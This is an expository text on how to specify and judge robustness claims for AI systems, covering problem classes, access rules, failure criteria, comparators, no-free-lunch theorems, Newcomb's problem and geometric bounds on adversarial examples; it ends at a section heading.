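# Defining a fair problem class for judging the robustness of AI systems

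## What a robustness claim has to specify

In machine learning, robustness is the ability of a system to keep performing acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. A program that recognises pedestrians in sunshine is robust to fog if it still recognises them in fog. A spam filter is robust to misspellings if spammers cannot use them to get past it. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness, but gives no metric or threshold. Standards are supposed to fill that gap, but Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that the existing standard for neural networks describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances".

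Every useful AI system fails in some circumstances, so a claim that a system is robust is false if it covers all circumstances, and incomplete if it covers only some without specifying which.

### Every system fails somewhere

A small task shows what "some circumstance defeats each of them" does and does not imply. A classifier, a system that sorts inputs into categories, is given a computer program that prints either 0 or 1 and then stops, and must predict which it prints. Classifier A is a single line of code that always answers 0. An opponent who has read that line can defeat it by submitting the program "print 1". Classifier B always answers 1, so "print 0" defeats it. A more sophisticated classifier can also be defeated, provided it always gives an answer. The opponent writes a program that runs the classifier on the program's own text and then prints the opposite of the prediction.

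So for every classifier there is some input that defeats it. But no single input defeats every classifier, because any program in the task prints 0 or 1, so either A or B gets it right. The first claim assumes an opponent who sees the classifier before choosing an input. The resulting failure is real, but it is not evidence that the classifier is worse than its rivals, because the same opponent would beat each rival with a different program.

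Most research on attacks follows the tailored order, in which the attacker optimises an attack against one known classifier. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) contrasts this with an attack that has to work against a whole class of classifiers at once. The second kind is harder to build, and impossible if the class contains every classifier, since one of them will correctly label whatever the attacker submits.

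Changing the admissible inputs changes the verdict too. If the task admits only programs that stop sooner than the classifier does, the opponent can no longer run the classifier inside one, so the trick fails. If it admits only a hundred listed programs, a lookup table can classify them all correctly. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) generalizes the point. Suppose someone claims that altering a task will lower a system's performance by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of tasks. The claim is false if even one permitted alteration lowers performance by more than ε on more than a fraction δ of tasks. (The printed theorem requires only a fraction above zero, which is enough only when δ is zero.) This result does little more than restate the definition, but it has the useful corollary that a claim is "semantically incomplete" if it omits the distribution of tasks or the family of alterations.

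### Average case and worst case

Some notation makes the missing pieces visible. A system *f* turns an input *x* into an output *f*(*x*), and *y* is the correct output. A distribution *D* gives the probability of meeting each pair (*x*, *y*). A loss ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) is a number for how bad the output is; in the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average-case risk is the expected loss over pairs drawn from *D*:

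average-case risk = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

With the 0-or-1 loss this is just the error rate. For the worst case, let *A*(*x*) be the perturbation set, the altered versions of *x* that an adversary may submit. The adversary is whoever or whatever picks the situation so as to make the system fail. Then

worst-case risk = E[ sup ℓ(f(x′), y), over all x′ in A(x) ]

where "sup", the supremum, is the least upper bound of the loss over the allowed set, and in practice the largest loss the adversary can cause. The expectation is still there on the outside: the picture arrives by chance and the adversary may only retouch it. An adversary who may also choose the picture removes the expectation, and then one bad picture is enough to bring the risk to its maximum.

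The two quantities can differ by almost the full range from 0 to 1. Suppose each picture has a thousand allowed versions and the classifier mislabels one of them. A version picked at random causes an error 0.1% of the time, but the worst-case risk is 1. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines a compromise that ignores a small proportion ρ of the allowed alterations and takes the lowest bound that holds for the rest. When ρ is zero, this is the same as the worst case, except that it ignores alterations of zero probability.

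The running example is an image classifier tested on slightly altered pictures. The usual test set is CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories. The usual rule, called an ℓ∞ constraint, lets the adversary shift each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 3% of the scale. An ℓ2 constraint instead limits the Euclidean size of the whole alteration, so it may allow a large change to a few pixels that the ℓ∞ constraint rules out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the norm (the way of measuring the change) and the radius (its maximum size) as part of the specification.

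### The four parts of a claim

Philosophers and auditors list similar requirements for a robustness claim. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) defines robustness as a relation between four things: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of permitted changes, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness claim as an assertion that an identified system will maintain stated behaviour under specified conditions, judged by stated criteria. Its example is a classifier that must maintain a minimum accuracy under random noise of a given severity. Passing that test gives no evidence about how the classifier handles blur or fog. For judging systems against adversaries and against each other, it helps to divide the specification into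 problem class, access rule, failure criterion and comparator.

The problem class is the set of situations in which the evaluator judges the system. These can be inputs, distributions, environments or opponents. For the image classifier, the class includes the photographs and the perturbation set.

The access rule fixes what the adversary knows about the system, how often it may query it, and whether it acts before or after the system is final. This rule is easy to leave out because a paper can report a pixel budget without it. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), a study of networks that detect changes in land cover, found that alterations made for one network did much less damage when used on another than alterations made with full access to the target. The paper warns that this does not show the networks are safe from attackers without full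 access, because the study did not test attackers who query the target or build a better substitute for it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) states that testing a fixed alteration against a fixed defence cannot support any claim about an attacker who knows the defence. Where there is no attacker, as with fog, the evaluator should describe the operating conditions rather than invent an attacker.

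The failure criterion determines which outputs count against the system. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) describes two criteria in common use. An altered input can count as a failure if the system's new answer differs from the truth, or if it differs from the system's answer to the original input. A classifier that labels a dog as a cat, and keeps that label under every alteration, fails under the first criterion but passes under the second. A criterion can also be precise enough for anyone to apply consistently without measuring anything people care about. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the hypothetical example of a chatbot safety test that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus".

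A robustness claim has to specify its comparator, the standard against which a score is judged. This could be the best possible system, the best in some fixed set, a rival, or a human. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers, trained on altered images to resist attack, with classifiers trained in the ordinary way. On ordinary images, the attack-resistant classifiers were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier on record, but only 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary classifiers with the same or a similar architecture. Both figures are correct. Only the 7.6-point gap comes close to isolating the effect of the training, but a buyer who could have chosen the best ordinary classifier instead needs the 12.0-point figure.

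A single network can illustrate all four parts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. It correctly labels 94.85% of unaltered test pictures. The table starts with a mild test and then varies the terms. The last two rows compare the 94.85% with different baselines.

| Part that changes | Terms of the test | Result |
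|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random noise up to 0.03 per pixel; the score is the average share of noisy copies with the right label | 97.64% |
| Problem class | Random noise up to 0.12 per pixel | 47.07% |
| Access rule | An attacker uses the network's internals to compute the alteration | 0.0% |
| Failure criterion | Noise up to 0.03, but a picture passes only if at least 99% of its noisy copies get the right label | 89.82% |
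| Comparator | Unaltered pictures, against the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's survey (99.50%) | 4.65 points behind |
| Comparator | Unaltered pictures, against a ResNet-18 trained to resist attack (83.83%) | 11.02 points ahead |

The starting score is higher than the accuracy on clean pictures because the noise scores count only pictures that the network already labels correctly. This is a further choice about what counts as failure. Zhang and colleagues defend it by arguing that a network that keeps giving a wrong answer is not robust. Over the whole test set, the score would fall from 97.64% to about 92.6%.

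### A test that predicts the system

The other running example is Newcomb's problem, from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Robert Nozick presented it in 1969 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a transparent box A holds $1,000, and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B.

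Given that accuracy, a one-boxer can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while a two-boxer can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. But whatever B contains when the agent chooses, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only B.

Three theories divide over this, each telling the agent to maximise expected utility but reading "if I do this" in its own way:

- Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, and so two-boxing, since no act can now change what is in the box.
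- Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news to learn of, and so one-boxing.
- Functional decision theory recommends the best output for the agent's decision procedure to have, counting its effect on accurate predictions of that procedure, and so one-boxing.

In the terms of the image example, the access rule is unusual because the predictor moves before the agent but has a good model of her. The dispute is over the comparator. Defenders of two-boxing compare the agent with someone who faces the same boxes, already filled, and takes only one. The two-boxer always gets more money in that comparison. Defenders of one-boxing compare her with other agents who meet the same predictor, and nearly all of those who take one box are rich. Two-boxers reply that the test rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares call it fair because the predictor responds to what the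 agent will choose, not to how she arrives at the choice.

### Bad problem classes

A claim can specify all four parts and still be worthless because the evaluator chose the class badly. For example, the class may demand something no useful system could deliver, so the test cannot separate good systems from bad ones. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, considers the requirement that a classifier of handwritten digits never change its answer when a realistic picture changes by less than some fixed amount. Suppose the classifier labels one picture 2 and another 3, and one can gradually morph the first into the second through realistic pictures. If each step of the morph is smaller than that amount, every picture must get the same label as the one before it. The last picture must then be labeled 2, which contradicts its label of 3. Only a classifier that gives every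 picture the same answer can pass. The argument assumes that an unbroken chain of realistic pictures exists, which Hornischer finds plausible but does not argue for. His main theorem does not need this assumption and relies on more abstract principles. No-free-lunch theorems treat every possible target equally, and a test that does this also cannot separate good systems from bad ones.

A class can also be so easy that passing is uninformative. Freiesleben and Grote observe that if no change to the modifier affects the target, robustness is "trivially given". For example, a classifier that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly robust if robustness only requires that its answer stay the same under attack, but it is right one time in ten when "cat" is one of ten equally common categories.

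A problem class can also be drawn around one system's strengths. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", a rule of always picking the option that comes earliest in the alphabet, and a predictor who rewards exactly the agents that follow this rule and punishes everyone else. The rule wins there but is useless on nearly every other problem. A milder version of this occurs whenever developers test a system on the disturbance they trained it for. Zhang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on pictures with uniform random noise, and it scored 99.12% on such noise up to 0.03 per pixel, but only between 0 and 0.28% against attacks that used the network's internals. An evaluator who reported only the noise score would be accurate but would mislead readers about the network's robustness.

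The last fault, irrelevance to use, is harder to spot from the numbers, because the test may be difficult, even-handed and well run. Freiesleben and Grote note that resistance to deliberate attack matters for a self-driving car but can be irrelevant to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. The bigger risk to the forecast is that people change their behaviour in response to it. What counts as failure also depends on the use. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that selects safe videos for children, where letting one harmful video through is worse than blocking several good ones, with a shoplifting detector, whose owner may accept false alarms in order to catch most thieves. They also note that a system that reads CT scans may have to withstand a different scanner model, a larger patient or another radiation dose. A hospital about to replace its scanner would learn little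 from the system's score on random pixel noise.

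## No-free-lunch theorems and their assumptions

The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner scores the same as blind guessing on a test that includes every possible problem and weights them all equally. An evaluator therefore cannot use such a test to avoid choosing a problem class. A learner here is any fixed rule that takes labelled examples and returns predictions for other inputs.

### Sixteen possible labellings

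Suppose there are only four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each labelled 0 or 1. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to label them, and any of these could be the truth. A learner receives two examples, *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, and must predict *c* and *d*. Four of the sixteen labellings fit the examples. The table shows how many of the two predictions are right under each of the four.

| True labels of *c* and *d* | Learner predicts 0, 0 | Learner predicts 1, 1 | Learner predicts 0, 1 |
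|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The learner that predicts 0, 0 continues the pattern in the examples, and the learner that predicts 1, 1 does the opposite. Both do equally well on average, as does a learner that predicts 1, 0. No learner can use the examples to do better, because the four remaining labellings all produce the same examples. Other labels for *a* and *b* would leave a different four labellings, but the average would be the same. Every learner therefore averages 50% on the unseen inputs over all sixteen labellings.

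Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that, with *n* inputs and *k* labels, k^(n−m) labellings are consistent with *m* examples. Each label for a new input occurs in exactly one in *k* of these labellings. For pictures in ten categories, a trained network and a program that always answers "cat" are therefore each right about a new picture in a tenth of the remaining labellings.

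### The average and the worst case

David Wolpert proved the best-known version of the theorem in the 1990s. It allows for noisy labels, so that the same input can have the label 1 on one occasion and 0 on another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, state it precisely. Inputs come from any distribution over a finite or countable set. At each input *x*, the label is 1 with probability *p*(*x*), and each *p*(*x*) is itself a random number, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the others. Then for every learning algorithm *A* and training sample *S* that leaves some inputs unseen,

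E[ error rate of A(S) on inputs outside S ] = 1/2

where the expectation covers both the random *p*(*x*) and the random sample. The reason is the same as in the table. The labels in the sample carry no information about *p* at a new input, where its average is still 1/2, so either prediction is wrong half the time.

Wolpert concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. He took this to mean that cross-validation, the standard practice of picking the learner that does best on data held back from training, has no more formal justification than anti-cross-validation, which picks the learner that does worst.

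Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove a worst-case version in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014). For any learner on a two-label problem, trained on a sample no larger than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some classifier makes no errors but the learner, with probability at least 1/7, has an error rate of at least 1/8.

The constants 1/8 and 1/7 come from the counting argument. With 2*n* equally likely inputs, *n* examples reveal the labels of at most half of them. Over all labellings, the learner's error on the unseen inputs averages 1/2, so its error on the whole set averages at least 1/4. At least one labelling must therefore give an expected error of at least 1/4. If *q* is the probability that the error on that labelling is 1/8 or more, the expected error is at most *q* + (1 − *q*)/8, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.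 For this bound to reach 1/4, *q* must be at least 1/7.

The two theorems support different conclusions. Wolpert's theorem shows that all learners have the same average error, but only under a particular weighting of the possible truths. The textbook version needs no weighting, but it implies only that each learner fails on some task that another learner would handle perfectly. One learner could still beat another on almost every task anyone will set. Wolpert also counts errors only on inputs that did not appear in training, while the textbook version counts errors on all inputs.

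Much of the criticism of Wolpert's result concerns the weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that weighting all truths equally assumes that learning is impossible, because the next label is a coin toss no matter how many examples came before it. They cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who described this as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". It is unsurprising that every learner does equally badly in such a universe.

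Wolpert anticipated this objection and argued that anyone who prefers other weights must justify them, and that among all possible weightings as many favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this second point repeats the same assumption one level up, by giving equal weight to the weightings. They also see no reason to suppose that learning problems are drawn from any distribution. They have the better case on the burden of proof, because choosing equal weights itself amounts to a strong claim that past labels are no guide to future ones.

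### Building a problem out of the learner

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that uses no averages. A predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s one bit at a time and has to forecast each bit before it appears. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's forecast, so it gets every bit wrong. But a computer program can generate that sequence, so a rival predictor that contains the program gets every bit right.

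For example, suppose a predictor first forecasts 0 and from then on forecasts that the last bit will repeat. For every forecast to be wrong, the first bit must be 1. The predictor then forecasts 1, so the second bit must be 0. The resulting sequence, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, is easy to continue.

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) develops this into a family of results. By his basic criterion, a predictor succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Reversing every forecast of a predictor produces an "evil twin" that succeeds on a separate set of sequences. Any predictor can also be improved by combining it with a specialist in a sequence that defeats it, and switching from one to the other after each mistake. The combination makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence that either of them eventually gets right for good, so it succeeds wherever the original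 did and on the extra sequence too. But some other sequence defeats the combination, so there are better and better predictors but no best one. This is hard to reconcile with the slogan that all learners are equivalent.

Belot also shows that failure is far more common than success. Once a predictor has stopped making mistakes, its forecasts match the rest of the sequence, so the opening up to that point determines the whole sequence. The successes are therefore countable, while the set of all infinite sequences is uncountable. If the sequences must also be computable, successes and failures are both countably infinite, and Belot needs a more technical notion of size to show that failures are more common.

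Putnam's opponent must know each forecast before choosing the next bit, so the problem is built from the learner's own forecasts. The program that runs a classifier on its own text and then prints the opposite of the answer works the same way. Wolpert's theorem needs no adversary, because the labels are random and do not depend on the learner. In the textbook version, the bad distribution depends on the learner but does not react to it as the examples come in.

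An evaluator can therefore block Putnam's construction by changing the access rule. If the predictor tosses a coin for each forecast, and the opponent must choose the bit before the toss, the predictor will be right about half the time. This does not affect Wolpert's result, which an evaluator can avoid only by changing how the problems are weighted. Decision theorists have a similar worry about "evil" problems, which are designed around the theory that loses on them.

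### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply is that the theorems concern "data-only" algorithms, which turn examples into predictions with no other input. Many standard methods also need a model, which the user has to supply. In empirical risk minimisation, for instance, the user specifies a set *F* of candidate classifiers, and the method picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training sample. If the *n* training examples and the test cases all come independently from the same distribution, then whatever that distribution is,

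expected error of the chosen classifier ≤ lowest error in F + √( ln|F| / 2n )

where |*F*| is the number of classifiers in the set. With a million classifiers and 10,000 examples, the last term is about 0.026, so the expected error is within 2.6 percentage points of the best that the set has to offer. By the same mathematics, a perverse method that picks the classifier with the most mistakes ends up within 2.6 points of the worst. Given *F*, then, there is a good reason to prefer the ordinary method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that nobody has ever formulated a condition under which the perverse method does better with the same *F*.

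This guarantee is consistent with Wolpert's theorem. Suppose there are so many possible inputs that test cases almost never repeat training examples. Under Wolpert's weighting, both methods then have an expected error of 50%. Since the ordinary method is within 2.6 points of the best classifier in *F*, even the best must average at least 47.4% error. Likewise, the worst must average at most 52.6%. The guarantee still holds, but no classifier in *F* averages much better than chance.

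Justifying a method relative to a model leaves the model itself to be justified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this will rest on further assumptions, which need justifying in turn. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism of David Hume, whose sceptical argument supposed that all reasoning from experience depends on one principle, the uniformity of nature. Sober replied that every such inference needs some assumption, but not necessarily the same one. His reply does not refute the sceptic, but it matches how people argue in practice. A radiologist asks whether next year's scans will resemble this year's, not whether nature is uniform.

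For robustness, the condition that training and test cases come from the same distribution matters more than the regress. The guarantee no longer holds when an adversary alters the pictures or a hospital changes its scanner. A low error rate on ordinary photographs therefore does not guarantee a low error rate on altered ones, even relative to a good model.

Deep learning raises another difficulty because a large neural network can represent almost any function, so the set *F* excludes almost nothing and the guarantee is empty. The bias that makes these networks succeed must come largely from how developers train them, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that method and model cannot be neatly separated here.

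### Whether real data are simple

Micah Goldblum and colleagues (2024) argue that the uniform average over all labellings is irrelevant because real data are not random. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data. Short programs are far fewer than possible strings, so most strings have no short description. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be compressed by more than ten bits. An average over all labellings is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. They hold that real data sets are among the compressible exceptions, that neural networks are likewise biased towards simple functions, and that this match explains why one type of model can work in so many domains.

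This may well be right as a description of current machine learning, and Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute it. But they ask what the complexity is relative to, and why anyone should expect it to stay low. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a language can be designed to make any chosen function short. They illustrate the problem with arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 18, which wraps around at 19 as hours do at 12. Suppose a function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess, *f*(*x*) = *x*, maps 0 to 0, but *f*(*x*) = *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9 also fits all three examples and maps 0 to 9.

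The large number of cubics, one of which was bound to fit, is not enough reason to reject this one, because it also belongs to a small set. There are 361 cubics that begin *x*³ − 4*x*², and the set of straight lines also has 361 members. Guarantees like the one for empirical risk minimisation depend on the size of the set, so they are the same for both. Most people feel that the set of cubics was chosen to fit the examples, but that feeling comes from a prior preference for straight lines, not from the theorem.

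Past success can't settle which preference is right either. In the example with four inputs, suppose a learner has already met a hundred complete tasks, and every one of them gave all four inputs the same label. Those tasks are equally compatible with each of the sixteen possible labellings for the next task. Ebtekar and colleagues call this "meta-no-free-lunch". If the only support for the compressibility reply is the record so far, the reply assumes what it needs to prove. An evaluator can still rely on compressibility, but should state it as an assumption about the world.

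*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) makes a related criticism of current explanations of deep learning. It starts from a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the pictures in a standard data set random labels. Ordinary networks learned the random labels almost perfectly but did badly on new pictures. With the true labels, the same networks fitted the training pictures and also did well on new ones, even though, according to classical theory, networks flexible enough to memorise noise should be unreliable.

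The usual explanation is that training favours a simple function among the many that fit the training data. This sounds like Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, but Sterkenburg and colleagues object that it mixes two kinds of simplicity. Classical theory has proofs about sets of classifiers, where a set is "simple" if it cannot fit every pattern of labels. The new explanations concern the simplicity of a single function, such as its smoothness, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this with good predictions. Functions that each look simple can form a set that is not simple in the classical sense. The curves sin(α*x*) have only one adjustable number, α, but as a set they can match every labelling of some collection of points, and such collections exist at every size.

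Sterkenburg and colleagues consider ways to fill the gap. One is to suppose that the world itself is simple, which they find hard to believe as a general claim. It would also be circular to infer the world's simplicity from the success of machine learning and then use it to explain that success. Another is that people make data simple by how they collect, sort and label it. If that is even partly true, a network's good results on CIFAR-10 might depend on the choices of the people who assembled the dataset, and a buyer could infer less from them about how the network would handle pictures that nobody has selected.

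### Competing only with accessible rivals

Ebtekar and colleagues propose their own answer, based on a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff induction predicts with a weighted mixture of all computer programs. A program *L* bits long gets a weight of about 2^(−L), so the mixture gives any sequence at least about 2^(−L) times the probability that the program gives it. The score is log loss, which is higher the less probability a predictor gave to what happened. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds the program's by at most about *L* bits, however long the sequence.

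They also let the mixture use everything its designer already has, such as files, software and the web, which they call an "information vantage point". A short command can then download a huge program, so the huge program counts as short. They prove that another program can beat the mixture by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data that is not available from the vantage point. A program containing next year's sports results would beat the mixture easily, but nobody has the information needed to write it.

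This changes the comparator but does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. Ebtekar and colleagues guarantee only that no accessible rival will be much better than their predictor, not that their predictor will be accurate. That is a reasonable standard for judging a learner, but it gives little assurance to someone whose safety depends on the learner being right. No computer can run the full mixture, and the guarantee covers only log loss. If each forecast must be 0 or 1 and the score is the number of mistakes, as it is in most robustness tests, Putnam's construction works again. The mixture is wrong about every bit, while either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 is right at least half the time.

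The ideal predictor could still help diagnose a failure. Ebtekar and colleagues mention image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. If an ideal predictor with the same training data would make the same mistake, a better algorithm will not help, and the developer needs data or assumptions that separate the bird from the background. They apply the same reasoning to safety training. Suppose some condition holds throughout training but not after release, and call a response "saferous" if it is safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. The training examples fit "saferous" exactly as well as they fit "safe". They suggest that most methods of tricking a language model into giving forbidden answers can be seen as introducing such a condition.

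### What follows for an evaluator

The theorems show that an evaluator must choose a problem class, but not which one. This applies even to claims of "general" intelligence. *The Relativity of AGI* argues that a system is general only relative to a distribution of tasks. If all problems count equally, every learner gets the same score. Choosing the smallest class does not help either, because the straight lines and the rigged cubics are equally small. The evaluator has to base the choice on knowledge of where people will use the system and what it will encounter there. An evaluator who expects future inputs to resemble past ones should state that assumption in the specification, where others can challenge it.

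The theorems are also a poor excuse for any particular failure. Suppose a pedestrian detector works in sunshine but not in fog, and its maker says that no system can be good at everything. The worst-case theorem implies that the maker's learning method fails on some task where another method would succeed, but it doesn't imply that this task is detecting pedestrians in fog. Showing that failure is unavoidable within a specified class requires a different kind of argument, such as the bounds on adversarial examples, which depend on how the inputs are distributed and how far an adversary may move them.

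## When adversarial examples are unavoidable

An adversarial example is an input that has been altered, usually slightly, so that a system gets it wrong. For certain kinds of data, any classifier that makes any mistakes has adversarial examples close to almost every input. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, which average over tasks, this result applies to a single fixed task. It follows from concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional space that puts almost every point close to any region holding a sizable share of the volume.

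### Concentration of measure

On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, a tenth of the surface lies within 0.1 of the plane of the equator. In 1,001 dimensions, the share rises to 99.8%. A point on the unit sphere in *n* dimensions has *n* coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so the average square is 1/*n*. A typical coordinate, such as the distance from the equator's plane, is therefore about 1/√*n* in size, or about 0.03 in 1,001 dimensions. The same is true of any equator, because the choice of pole is arbitrary.

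Nearly all of the southern hemisphere is therefore a short step from the northern one. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use a known bound on this effect. The points within a distance ε of a hemisphere, measured along the surface, make up at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the whole sphere. For *n* = 1,001 and ε = 0.1 this is 99.6%, compared with about 55% on the globe. By a result called the isoperimetric inequality, the hemisphere is also the worst case. Any other region that covers at least half the sphere, even one made of scattered specks, comes within ε of at least as many points.

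The same bound applies to a small error region. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a region *E* that covers 1% of this sphere.

1. Add to *E* every point within 0.091 of it, and suppose that the enlarged region still covered less than half the sphere.
2. The rest of the sphere would then cover more than half, so by the bound it would come within 0.091 of more than 99% of all points.
3. But no point of *E* is within 0.091 of the rest, so *E* would have to fit into the remaining share, which is less than 1%. This is a contradiction, so the enlarged region covers at least half the sphere.
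4. Enlarging it by another 0.1 brings it to at least 99.6%.

Although only 1% of points are errors, 99.6% of all points lie within 0.191 of one. For comparison, two random points are typically about 1.57 apart. The result holds regardless of how the classifier works or where its errors are.

### Two theorems and their assumptions

Real pictures do not lie on a sphere. If each of a picture's *n* pixel values runs from 0 to 1, the picture is a point in an *n*-dimensional cube. Shafahi and colleagues prove a theorem for the cube under three conditions:

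- Each class *c* has a probability density that never exceeds some finite number *U*. This is 1 if the class spreads evenly over the whole cube and 2 if it spreads evenly over half of it.
- The classifier gives every point in the cube a label and cannot abstain.
- The classifier assigns at most half of the cube to the class in question.

Then, for a random picture from that class, the probability that the classifier either mislabels it or changes its label under some alteration of ℓ2 size at most ε is at least

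1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

With *U* = 2 and ε = 1, this is 99.94%. Pictures the size of those in CIFAR-10 have 3,072 values, so opposite corners of the cube are about 55 apart, and a change of size 1 alters a typical value by less than 2% of the scale. A similar theorem covers an adversary who may change a few values by any amount. With *U* = 2, changing 136 of the 3,072 values is enough for 99% of the class. On the sphere, the bound is 1 − *V*√(π/8) · exp(−(*n* − 1)ε²/2), where *V* is the highest density relative to an even spread.

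These theorems apply even to a classifier that makes no mistakes on unaltered pictures. If two classes each fill half the cube, almost every picture lies near the true border, so a perfect classifier is vulnerable too. In these theorems, any change of label counts, even if the altered picture no longer belongs to its old class.

They also provide almost no information about the usual ℓ∞ test. The formula is the same for that constraint, and at 8/255 it gives a negative number even when *U* = 1. Shafahi and colleagues note that this is not a weakness in their proof. If a classifier only checks whether one pixel value is above one half, and pictures are spread evenly over the cube, an adversary who may shift each value by up to 8/255 can change the answer for only about 6% of them.

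Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, proves a more general result, the "strong no free lunch theorem". It replaces the bounded density with a condition called Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. Under this condition, it must be possible to shift probability from the distribution of inputs within one class to any other distribution ν with a root-mean-square movement of at most σ√(2*K*), where *K* is the relative entropy, a measure of how much ν differs from the class's own distribution. A normal distribution satisfies this if its standard deviation is at most σ in every direction. Uniform distributions over spheres and the outputs of many image-generating networks that start from normally distributed noise also satisfy it, each with its own value of σ.

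Let *e* be the classifier's ordinary error rate on the class, which must be above zero, and let ε₀ = σ√(2 ln(1/*e*)). Robust accuracy is the share of the class that the classifier labels correctly under every alteration of size up to ε. For any ε of at least ε₀,

robust accuracy ≤ exp( −(ε − ε₀)² / 2σ² ).

The table gives this ceiling for σ = 1, where two random members of a normally distributed class with 3,072 independent values are about 78 apart.

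| Size of alteration | Ceiling if the error rate is 1% | Ceiling if the error rate is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | None |
| 4 | 63% | None |
| 5 | 15% | None |
| 6.07 | 1% | 72% |
| 8 | Under 0.001% | 2.3% |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000 raises the point where the ceiling begins only from 3.03 to 5.26. However, the theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors.

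The distances here are ℓ2 distances, or distances along the surface on which the data lie. Dohmatob also states an ℓ∞ version, in which the critical size shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. That version fails for a classifier that makes mistakes only when one particular coordinate is too large, because changing the other coordinates doesn't help an adversary.

### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known experiment on this geometry. The task was to tell apart points from two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

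They then searched for errors by starting at a random point and moving along its sphere in whatever direction made the network's answer worse. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error they found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to an error is at most on the order of Φ⁻¹(1 − *e*)/√*n*, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of one in ten million, that is about 0.23, so the errors were about as far away as the geometry allowed.

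However, the task itself is easy. A rule that checks whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre makes no errors and withstands any alteration smaller than 0.15. Gilmer and colleagues also tried a simpler network whose hidden units square their inputs. It found a perfect boundary when given unlimited training data. When trained on a million points, it again made no errors in 20 million tests, but its boundary was badly warped in most directions and adversarial examples remained.

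*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) offers another solution, which needs only a modest number of training points. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius *r* are almost always about *r*√2 apart. If we link every pair closer than a threshold slightly above √2, the points on the inner sphere form one dense cluster and those on the outer sphere stay isolated. A classifier built on these links is almost never wrong, even under attack. The theorem about the spheres is correct, but it assumes a nonzero error rate, which came from how people trained the networks.

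### Testing the assumptions on real pictures

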